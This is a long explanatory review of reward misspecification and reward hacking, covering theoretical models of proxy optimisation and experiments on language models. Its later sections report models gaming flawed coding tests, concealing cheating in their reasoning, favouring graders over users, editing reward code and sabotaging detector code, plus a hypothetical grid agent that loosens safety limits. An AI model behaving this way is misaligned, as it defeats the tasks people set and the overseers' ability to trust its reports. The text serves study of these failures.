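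A policy can exploit a hackable reward by very rarely giving a reply that the reward vastly overrates. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Replies that score above a million then occur once in 10¹⁸ tries. A policy that gives one of them once in 100,000 tries instead raises its average score by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. Nearly all its replies are the same as before, so their true value has hardly changed. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would prevent this change.

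The result is less alarming for light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice, and without independence even light-tailed errors can do harm. In one of their examples, the error averages zero for every reply, but only replies of middling value have any error. The highest-scoring replies are then mostly middling ones that the reward model happens to overrate.

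One study looked for heavy tails in the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of random texts and chatbot replies. Most of the scores looked light-tailed. The study also searched for texts that would earn extreme scores. If a chatbot used the best one 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out others that would raise the score more.

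Even with heavy tails, training may not find the policies that exploit them, and a reward with an upper limit avoids the problem. Many narrow task rewards have such a limit. For example, a robot can wash only so many plates in an evening. Trading profits have no upper limit, and financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the reward would not be a good fix for trading, because it would give the agent no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

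### Does a narrow reward meet the weaker standards?

The angle θ between a narrow reward and people's values is usually large. Suppose people value m things equally and the robot can change each one independently. A reward that includes k of them has cos θ = √(k/m). If it includes one of a hundred, θ is 84 degrees, so 47% of the random changes that raise the reward make life worse overall. The angle is smaller if the things people value tend to improve together, and larger if the task takes time or money away from the others.

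The same reward can do much better when judged by its correlation under a reference policy. If the reference is a considerate human cleaner, the cat is fine every evening, so its welfare doesn't weaken the correlation between clean plates and a good evening, and a reward for plates could easily pass the test. But by choosing that cleaner, the designer has supplied most of the values missing from the reward, and the penalty keeps the robot close to that cleaner's behavior.

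In both cases the designer needs some information about the broad reward, but much less than they would need to write that reward down. The designer could in principle estimate the angle θ with a survey. If people judged 1,000 random changes in the robot's behaviour and disagreed with the narrow reward on 333, θ would be about 60 degrees, plus or minus 3. Karwowski and colleagues also suggest estimating θ from expert judgements, or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. But it is hard to see how people could judge random changes to everything a household robot might do.

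The correlation is easier to estimate, because people need to judge only what the reference policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's average squared error over that behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation r is at least 1 − ε.

Rare disasters make such estimates unreliable. Suppose the value of an evening normally has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the number of clean plates. On one evening in 10,000, the cleaner causes a fire that lowers the value by 1,000. If fires are unrelated to the number of plates, the correlation across all evenings is only 0.09. But a sample of 1,000 evenings has a 90% chance of containing no fire, and a designer who relied on such a sample would set the penalty at less than half the strength the bound requires.

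A hackable reward doesn't have to do much damage if training stays close to behaviour that people already have good reason to trust. The guarantee weakens quickly as the agent moves away from that behaviour, and it doesn't apply to a policy that does something the reference policy never does. This makes it less useful for agents trained to find methods no person has tried.

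## What happens to the values a narrow objective leaves out?

A hackable reward makes harm possible, but we can't tell from hackability alone where an agent will end up if it keeps optimising. Several models address that question, and most describe the state of the world the agent brings about rather than its policy.

### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features that people want more of. People's utility depends on the whole list, but the designer gives the robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the features and increases with each of them.

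The robot can't raise every feature at once, because each one uses up some of a shared resource, such as money, land or time, and total use must stay within a fixed limit. Each feature also has a lowest possible value. The robot can change the world along any path within these limits, as long as the proxy eventually gets as high as it can go.

Their first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. The proof is short:

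1. Suppose that some omitted feature is still above its minimum in the final state.
2. Lower it slightly. The proxy stays the same because it doesn't depend on this feature, and the change frees some of the resource.
3. Spend the freed resource on a feature that the proxy does include. The new state is within the limits and has a higher proxy score.
4. So the robot hadn't finished optimising, which contradicts the assumption that this was the final state.

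The theorem holds for any proxy of this kind, so even one that covers 99 features out of 100 drives the last one to its minimum. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal" for people, since the omitted feature may have been a poor use of the resource.

The main illustration is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four features can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure. In the simulation, total utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

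For example, suppose the four features start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can go below zero. As the system shifts attention to the first two, it can pass through the best possible state, 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20. It ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which leaves the designers worse off than before they switched the system on.

### An example with two features

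Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an even simpler case. Let x be the amount of happiness in the world and y the amount of beauty. People value x + y. Neither can go below zero, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

so each extra unit of a feature doubles what that feature costs. The best state divides the resource equally. Each feature then costs 10, which makes x and y about 3.32 and their total about 6.64.

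Suppose the designer rewards only x because beauty, y, is hard to measure. The robot lowers y to 0, which still uses 1 unit of resources. The remaining 19 units raise x to about 4.25, and since y is 0, the total is also about 4.25.

Whether this is a loss depends on the world's starting state. The table assumes that the robot uses up any spare resource before it starts to cut y.

| Start (x, y) | Value at the start | Value when the spare resource is gone | Final value |
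|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

People who start at (3, 3) end up worse off, and people who start at (2, 2) end up slightly better off. In both cases the robot first does some good, then passes through the state (4, 2), which is worth 6, on its way to the final state. From there it gives up 2 units of beauty for a quarter of a unit of happiness, so people would be better off in both cases if the robot stopped early.

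A more wasteful robot could do harm from its first step, because in the model it can give up a large amount of y for a tiny gain in x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who has to plan for the worst such robot can do no better than switch it off immediately. Their more hopeful results assume that the robot cuts an omitted feature only when it can use all the resources this frees.

### When does neglect leave people worse off?

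Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which fully optimising an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. The condition is that, for every number u, the states within the resource limit that have a utility of at least u form a compact set, ignoring the lower limits on values. Roughly, this means that if the world changes far enough in any direction, it either exceeds the resource limit or has a utility below u.

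If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will push utility below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough. Neth's example meets the condition. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would push it all the way down to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and the total would fall from 4.25 to −5.68.

The condition tends to hold when each feature adds less utility per additional unit of resource as it grows. When the condition fails, leaving out a feature can be harmless. Neth gives an example in which x + y can be at most 5, people value x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of resource always does twice as much good when spent on y as on x, so people would want the robot to neglect x.

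Neth argues that the condition is too weak to explain actual harm, because the theorem requires an omitted feature that can fall low enough, and perhaps none can. In the example, people who start at (2, 2) are safe only because beauty can't go below zero. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. If we rescale the example's values to lie between 0 and 1 without changing their order, the condition fails, yet people who start at (3, 3) still end up in a state they like less.

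Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance.** At least one omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Given the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that the proxy's final state is not the best one, and Actual Balance implies that it is worse than the present state. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts, because the best state has a y of 3.32. Actual Balance holds if the world starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails if the world starts at (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

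Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, so the argument depends on whether the condition is true of the real world. Neth believes it is, on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. The condition is easy to accept for a narrow task reward, because such a reward omits thousands of features and only one of them has to satisfy it. Hardly anyone would accept the worst possible state of human health in return for any number of clean plates. The condition is more doubtful for a proxy that omits only minor things, such as the number of ornaments on a shelf.

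Neth also defines two measures of the loss from optimizing a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best state minus the value of the proxy's final state. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the present state minus the value of the final state. In the example, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.40 (calculated from unrounded values) from either start. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

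The ideal loss is the most a designer should give up to get a better objective. If the designer would lose less than 2.40, in the same units, by measuring beauty and rewarding it correctly, the designer should do so. This comparison is central to what Neth sees as a dilemma between broad utility functions, which nobody can write down, and narrow ones, which fail in the long run.

### Objectives that score only outcomes

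*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to keep it safe. It covers objectives that score what the agent brings about and ignore how it does so. These are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. An agent that learns by imitating people is instead scored directly on its actions.

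The paper defines a catastrophe as a result below some chosen threshold between two values. The higher one, the *contemporary value*, is the best expected value from an agent that knows nothing about its environment or people's values. Such an agent is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot that falls over and stays there because an untrained neural network controls it. The lower one, the *primordial value*, is the best expected value from an agent that knows its environment perfectly but optimises an arbitrary objective. The paper takes this value to be close to zero, because such an agent can rearrange the world to pursue a meaningless goal.

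One of the paper's examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, it will struggle to get even one change accepted. But suppose it is highly competent and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. So the agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which risks a severe blackout.

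The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if its expected result is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) · D.

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses, the first with a probability of heads equal to the threshold and the second with a probability of heads equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

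The formula is easier to understand in a simplified version from the paper. Suppose the world is in one of 1,000 equally likely situations, and each outcome is possible in only one of them. The agent will find out which situation it is in, but the designer has to write the reward beforehand, so the reward must contain guidance for all 1,000 situations even though the agent will use it for only one. If 1% of outcomes are good and the designer wants a good one at least half the time, the reward needs at least 2.3 bits of guidance per situation, or about 2,300 bits in total.

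The paper concludes that real tasks would need a prohibitive amount of information. It suggests that describing one outcome for the coding agent, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. This estimate seems too high, because D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe them. If D is 2.3 bits and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 290 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. The minimum becomes prohibitive only if p is far smaller or good outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

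The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday. A second theorem lets the designer sort outcomes into groups of equal value, and p then measures how attainable a whole group is. The paper argues that p could still be tiny, but only by assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a capable agent can nearly always bring about some outcome in a group such as "the grid runs as it did before", then p is close to 1 and the bound is only a few bits.

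A third theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker agents. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from that choice. For any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a strength of optimisation with which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others.

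To prove this, the paper constructs a proxy by adding a lot of random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. A slight shift towards the policies that score well on this proxy raises the true value on average, at a rate proportional to how much the starting policies differ in true value. The noise cancels out because it is as likely to raise the score of a bad policy as a good one. With stronger optimisation, the agent seeks out the outcomes whose scores the noise inflates most. Limited capability can therefore be both safe and useful, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that the improvement is large or that every proxy will produce one.

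### Proxies that pass a strict test

The fear that a small error in an objective could ruin everything predates these theorems. In the essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a powerful AI whose designers forgot to specify one dimension of human value. As *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic* recounts, leaving out boredom might produce an endlessly repetitive future.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine more general errors in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, then let it optimise the world. As the agent gains power, it makes the states it values most increasingly likely. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if its optimisation drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, regardless of where the world starts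 or which optimisation method the agent uses.

In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and each can go straight or turn. If both turn, they crash.

| First train, second train | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight, turn | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turn, straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Turn, turn (crash) | 0 | 1 |

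The agent agrees with people about three states out of four, but it ranks the crash highest. We can calculate the effect using an optimiser that multiplies each state's probability by e^(kv), where v is the agent's value for that state, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If all four states start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% when k is 0, 31% when k is 1, 70% when k is 10 and 99% when k is 50.

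Cross and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in any finite world where people rate no state as perfect and don't value all states equally. Suppose the test allows the agent to disagree with people about at most a fraction β of the |X| states. If β is at least 1/|X|, the agent can make one error and still pass, and giving the worst state the highest score is enough to make it catastrophic. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million states, and the agent's values would have to be right about every one of them to rule this out.

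The result is milder if people do rate some states as perfect. Scores can't go above 1, so a catastrophic agent has to underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one. If people gave the top score to "straight, straight", for example, the agent would need at least two errors to be catastrophic. This protection requires the agent's scores to have the same upper limit as people's.

In a second framework, both the world and the values vary continuously. The agent passes if it rarely disagrees with people by more than a small tolerance. Cross and colleagues show that some catastrophic agent always passes, however strict the test. Its value function can be the human one plus a thin spike at the worst state, just high enough that the agent values that state most. If the spike covers a millionth of the states that the researchers sample from, a test on 10,000 random states has a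 99% chance of missing it.

The third framework is closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but its proxy includes every feature people care about. The agent errs only in how it weighs those features against each other. A restaurant agent might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but give satisfaction so little weight that it serves bad meals in order to serve as many as possible.

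An agent like this ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no feature can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that for any point on the frontier, including the one people like least, some proxy of this kind leads to that point or as close to it as we like. In Neth's example, the worst possible result is therefore 4.25, not 0. The robot ends there if its objective is x + wy and the weight w is below 1/19, which is so low that including beauty has the same effect as leaving it out.

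In the same example, if the designer gives beauty half its proper weight, the robot ends at about (3.74, 2.74). That state is worth 6.47, only 0.17 less than the best state, even though the robot optimises without restraint. The theorems of Cross and colleagues show that bad proxies exist, but they do not establish how likely training is to produce one.

Cross and colleagues admit that the proxy with the spike is "not particularly natural", and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. Estimating the danger would require assigning a probability to each proxy. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that training favours simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

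The designer of a narrow task reward writes an objective that ignores the cat, so we don't have to assume that training produced one by accident. Since the omission is certain, whether it does harm depends on the other assumptions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

### Do features really compete for a fixed resource?

The theorem assumes that features compete, meaning that the robot can get more of one by giving up some of another. The third step of the proof relies on this, because the robot there uses whatever it saves by cutting an omitted feature. If harming the cat doesn't help a robot wash dishes, full optimisation gives the robot no reason to harm the cat or to avoid harming it, so whether the cat gets harmed depends on side effects and chance.

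Some features support one another. The economics textbook section *19.4 Multi-tasking without Homogeneity* explains that a stronger incentive for one activity tends to increase its complements and reduce its substitutes. Suppose that in Neth's example happiness can't exceed beauty by more than 1, perhaps because people become miserable in ugly surroundings. A robot that maximises happiness then has to preserve beauty, and it ends at (3.74, 2.74), with a total of 6.47 instead of 4.25.

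An agent with a narrow objective protects other things people value only as long as it needs them to reach its goal. For example, a delivery company that cares only about parcels will feed its horses well until it can buy trucks. The more ways an agent has of reaching its goal, the less likely it is to need any particular thing that people value.

The resource may not be fixed either. An agent that raises productivity could make people better off even if it neglects much of what they value. If the limit in Neth's example rose from 20 to more than 65, the robot's final state would be worth more than 6, and people who started at (3, 3) would gain. Beauty would still be at zero, and growth makes up for this only because people in the example would give up all beauty for enough happiness. Growth wouldn't help anyone who considered a world without beauty worthless.

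New abilities can also add to the list of features. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that giving an agent more tools creates more ways for a job to go wrong, because tools interact. If every tool and every pair of tools needs its own check, then 10 tools need 55 checks and 100 tools need 5,050. A designer who adds five checks per tool would cover 91% of the checks needed for 10 tools and 10% of those needed for 100.

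They are too quick to reject one overall score as a solution to this, arguing that a single number measures only one dimension. People's utility in these models is also a single number, and it depends on every feature. An overall score could in principle include every feature too, though it might give some the wrong weights.

### Partial optimisation

These models all either assume that the agent eventually optimises its objective completely or reach their worst conclusions only in that limit. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that trained models never fully satisfy their objectives, because a model can't represent every function, and training uses limited data and stops short of the best solution. This weakens the prediction that omitted features fall to their minimum. But an agent that departs from its objective in unplanned ways may not be safe even if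 the objective is right. Neth adds that an agent may lack the control to push features to their minimum, or outside events may prevent it, but thinks it unwise to rely on either.

Wang and Huang studied an agent that only partly optimises for its evaluation. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort between several qualities of its work, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The agent gives weight λ to the evaluation and weight 1 − λ to what people want. Wang and Huang prove that if λ is above zero and extra effort brings diminishing returns, the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than people would like.

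Suppose the agent can divide 100 units of effort between two qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. People value both equally, but the evaluation gives full weight to the first and none to the second.

| Weight on the evaluation, λ | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
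| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

When λ is 0.5, the agent noticeably neglects the second quality, but people lose only about 5% of the total. Most of the damage comes as λ approaches 1. An agent that has learned even a modest part of people's values from elsewhere, such as examples of human behaviour, may therefore do much less harm than the omitted-features theorem predicts.

The amount of optimisation that is dangerous also varies from one proxy to another. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The weaker claim is that every wrong objective becomes dangerous at some amount of optimisation, and the stronger one is that a single amount is dangerous for all of them.

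In Neth's example, a robot that starts at (3, 3) and is rewarded only for happiness leaves people worse off once happiness (x) passes 4, or 94% of its maximum. If the reward instead gives beauty half its proper weight, the robot can optimise completely and still leave people better off than at the start, so even the weaker claim fails there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly notes that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce what people get, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

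Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that full optimisation is harmless in their model if the robot has to leave every omitted feature unchanged. The proxy then only has to match how people value the included features, given the current level of the others. From (3, 3), the robot would raise happiness to 3.58, keep beauty at 3 and stop. But the designer would need a way to protect features that the objective leaves out, and may not have a complete list of them.

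## Do systems trained on narrow rewards act against broader values?

A system trained on a flawed reward function does not necessarily inherit the flaw. A narrow reward ranks some policies in the wrong order, but the system might never come near those policies. It might also earn plenty of reward without making reward its goal.

### What a reward does during training

Turner (2022) gave the best-known version of this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward, and argued that reinforcement learning will not usually produce one.

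Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the steps that led to it, such as spotting trash and picking it up. Even if the robot later becomes capable enough to work out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened that behavior.

Turner added that selecting for reward also selects for anything correlated with reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their goal. Turner concluded that researchers should stop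 looking for objectives that are safe to maximise, because training won't produce an agent that maximises them.

We can check how far this objection reaches with the dishwashing robot. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the kind Turner had in mind, each action has a score that sets its probability. On average, an update changes the score of action a in proportion to

π(a) · [R(a) − R̄],

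where π(a) is the action's current probability and R̄ is the robot's average reward. If the robot washes quickly, washes carefully and waits equally often, for rewards of 2, 1 and 0, then R̄ is 1 and the push towards quick washing is ⅓ × (2 − 1), or about 0.33. Now add a fourth action, tampering with the reward counter, which pays 1,000 but which the robot tries only once in a billion steps. The push towards tampering is about a millionth, and in a training run of a million steps the robot will almost certainly never try it.

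The objection is therefore strong against the fear that an agent will seize control of its own reward, but weak against the fear that it will break glasses. The robot sometimes washes quickly, so training strengthens quick washing whether or not the robot ever represents reward as a goal. On average, such updates increase the return J, which is the quantity the theorem is about. It also doesn't help much if the robot ends up pursuing the task instead of the reward, because a robot whose only goal is clean plates has no more reason to spare the cat than one whose only goal is points.

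Turner acknowledged not having analysed language models trained first on text and then with reinforcement learning. Most of today's AI agents are trained this way, and they have already learned a lot about both human values and cheating when reinforcement learning begins.

### Nine flawed rewards

The cleanest evidence about narrow rewards comes from agents with no such knowledge. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards by hand for four simulated environments: highway traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. Some rewards underweighted something that mattered, and others measured the wrong thing or only part of the right thing. Laidlaw and colleagues later used three of these simulators to test their penalties.

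Pan and colleagues varied how capable the agents were, for instance by giving them larger networks or more training. With five of the nine proxy rewards, more capable agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward. The change was sometimes abrupt. When trained on the traffic proxy, networks below a certain size drove in a way that helped other cars, while larger ones blocked the on-ramp.

These agents were not trained on text and received no prompts, so their behaviour came from the reward and the simulator. The other four rewards did no visible harm, although by the theorem they are almost certainly hackable too. Pan and colleagues chose their proxies to be flawed, so neither number measures how often a real designer's reward would fail. The trend with capability is more informative, because it means a designer can't infer from a weak agent's good behaviour that the same reward will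 suit a stronger one.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none.

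The model was trained to imitate examples, without any reward, so this isn't direct evidence about rewards. But one of the controls is relevant to them. Training on the same kind of code did not produce the effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would behave this way, and not just the habit of writing bad code.

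MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect with a real reward in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents or prompts describing ways to make coding tests pass without solving the problem. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it got worse on every measure of misalignment they used. When they asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

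Sabotaging a detector earned no reward on the coding tasks. The theorem describes changes that raise the narrow return and lower the broad one, but this change lowered the broad return without affecting the narrow one. It was a side effect of how the model generalised, and we couldn't have predicted it by comparing the two reward functions.

Three measures reduced the spread of misalignment. The first was to prevent the model from cheating. The second was to make its later safety training more varied, because training on ordinary chats had made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. The third was to say in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With that prompt, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

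The third result is hard to explain if a bad reward is enough to make a bad agent. The reward and the cheating were the same with and without the new prompt. The prompt changed what cheating meant in context, and the model could interpret that meaning only because of its pretraining. A narrow reward can evidently cause broad misalignment in a language model, but how much it causes depends on factors outside the reward.

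### How a coding agent learns to cheat

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed this process step by step. They trained open language models on programming problems and rewarded them for the share of tests they passed. The tests were incomplete and had three known loopholes. They measured the true score with a complete set of tests that the models never trained on.

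In the main experiment, which used a 14-billion-parameter model, the proxy score rose to 0.86. The true score rose to 0.49 at around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, a pattern also seen in the true return in the gridworlds of Karwowski and colleagues. By the end, about 65% of the model's solutions passed the flawed tests but almost entirely failed the complete ones.

Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same set of solutions at regular points in training and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and why. Two other AI models graded the answers.

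- By about step 27, the model had begun to judge whether a solution was correct.
- By step 47, it had begun to predict what the tests would accept.
- By step 103, it could describe how to exploit the difference.
- From step 164, it cheated on at least a quarter of problems.

The model also became more candid about cheating. It described solutions that cheated as correct 82% of the time at step 40 and 14% at step 200. At step 200, it acknowledged in 74% of cases that they didn't solve the problem.

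Beigi and colleagues propose using these answers as an early warning, since a high score on all three questions came about 40 steps before sustained cheating. But in this run the warning would have come at step 124, after the true score had peaked, and a developer who waited for visible cheating would have lost even more of that score.

At step 180, the researchers tried changing the reward. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to cheating through the third. When they switched to the complete tests, cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and eventually to 3%. But the model's answers showed that it still understood the loopholes as well as before, and when the researchers restored the flawed tests, it returned to sustained cheating in 22 steps instead of 164.

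The complete tests are also a narrow reward, because they score only whether a program works. While training used them, the model mostly stopped cheating, and about half its solutions were honest and correct. This narrow training did no visible harm, partly because the model could do little in its environment except write programs. The result also counts against the strongest reading of a recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which calls hacking an "inevitable consequence" of compressing many human aims into one score. The survey is right that a fabricated proof can earn the same score as a valid one. But whether a model learns to fabricate proofs depends on which kind it finds easier to produce and how often the grader misses the difference.

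Beigi and colleagues also tested their checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different stages of training, on open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. Checkpoints that understood the loopholes better gave more misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.87. Understanding rose about 45 steps before misalignment did. But both increased as training went on, and Beigi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that one causes the other.

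### When the prompt forbids cheating

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on a similar reward with loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes, with instructions that ranged from asking the model to use them to forbidding it. All four models learned to cheat. Forbidding the cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it, so training on the reward weakened the models' compliance with an explicit instruction.

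In the other version, the models learned about the loopholes from documents before reinforcement learning began, and the prompt didn't mention cheating. All four cheated again. Two of them almost always left the cheating out of their written reasoning or passed it off as legitimate, and the other two did so about 30% of the time.

Both versions supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, as Anthropic's experiment had. This is a reasonable stand-in for what a large model might learn in ordinary training, but it means we can't tell from these experiments how often a model would find the loopholes without help.

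### Cheating that the reward didn't teach

Hu and colleagues then took models that had not trained on the leaky reward and showed them code that the trained models had written for different problems. The table gives the share of first attempts that cheated after a model had seen ten examples from one of the trained models. The last column covers only problems on which the first attempt failed, and gives the share on which the model cheated when it retried after seeing the test results.

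| Model | Cheated on first attempt | Cheated after feedback on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% |

A low cheating rate can mean that a model was unwilling to cheat or that it couldn't copy the trick. GPT-5.5 was capable enough to copy it, but doesn't appear to cheat until it fails and has to try again.

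Examples from a model that had only the leaky reward, or only the documents, produced almost no cheating in other models. In this experiment, the reward led to a habit that spread only when the model also had knowledge from the documents.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating will grow as models learn from one another's code. Suppose each model sees k earlier solutions that passed the tests. Let θ be the chance that it cheats successfully if exactly one of them cheated, and let u be the chance that it solves the problem honestly if none did. While cheating is rare, each round multiplies its share among passing solutions by about

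kθ / u.

With k at 5 and θ at 5%, a model that solves 80% of problems honestly has a factor of 0.31, so cheating dies out. If the problems are so hard that it solves only 20% honestly, the factor rises to 1.25 and cheating grows. Cheating spreads most easily when the task is nearly impossible, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

People use "reward hacking" to mean two things, which these experiments help to separate. The first is when training reinforces behaviour that exploits a loophole in the reward. The second is when a model cheats on a task it has been given, for whatever reason. The four trained models did both. A chatbot that learns to flatter people because flattery earns good ratings does the first without cheating on any stated task. The models in the table did the second. This experiment's leaky reward hadn't trained them to cheat, but their developers' training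 may have reinforced something similar earlier.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. This is not direct evidence about rewards, because AISI defines cheating as actions that go beyond the scope of a task, regardless of how the model was trained. A model might cheat because its training rewarded cheating, because it has read about other models cheating, or because well-designed training taught it never to give up. A developer can close a loophole in the reward, but a model that cheats out of persistence needs training that makes it acceptable to report failure.

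### Whose approval does a model pursue?

Højmark and colleagues tested Turner's objection more directly. As long as the grader approves of the right things, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained models on invented documents describing grader preferences that conflict with what users or developers want, then checked whose preferences the models followed.

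Researchers, most of them at the evaluation group Apollo Research, used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. According to Apollo, these checkpoints often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and tended to do so more as training went on.

This weakens Turner's prediction for language models. The likely reason, a possibility the essay left open, is that a model that has read about graders and rewards can reason about them from the start of reinforcement learning, so training can strengthen that reasoning. This is still far from a model that pursues the reward signal for its own sake. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed, from flattering users' political views to more blatant cheating, then gave them access to the code that calculated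 their reward. The models rewrote it in fewer than 1% of trials.

The safety of a narrow reward depends a good deal on whether the model learns to pursue the task or the grader's approval. A coding model that pursues the task will try to write working code, while one that pursues approval will do whatever it expects the grader to accept, which may differ from the task in any new setting. The reward trains neither model to pursue anything the grader can't detect.

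### The July 2026 incident

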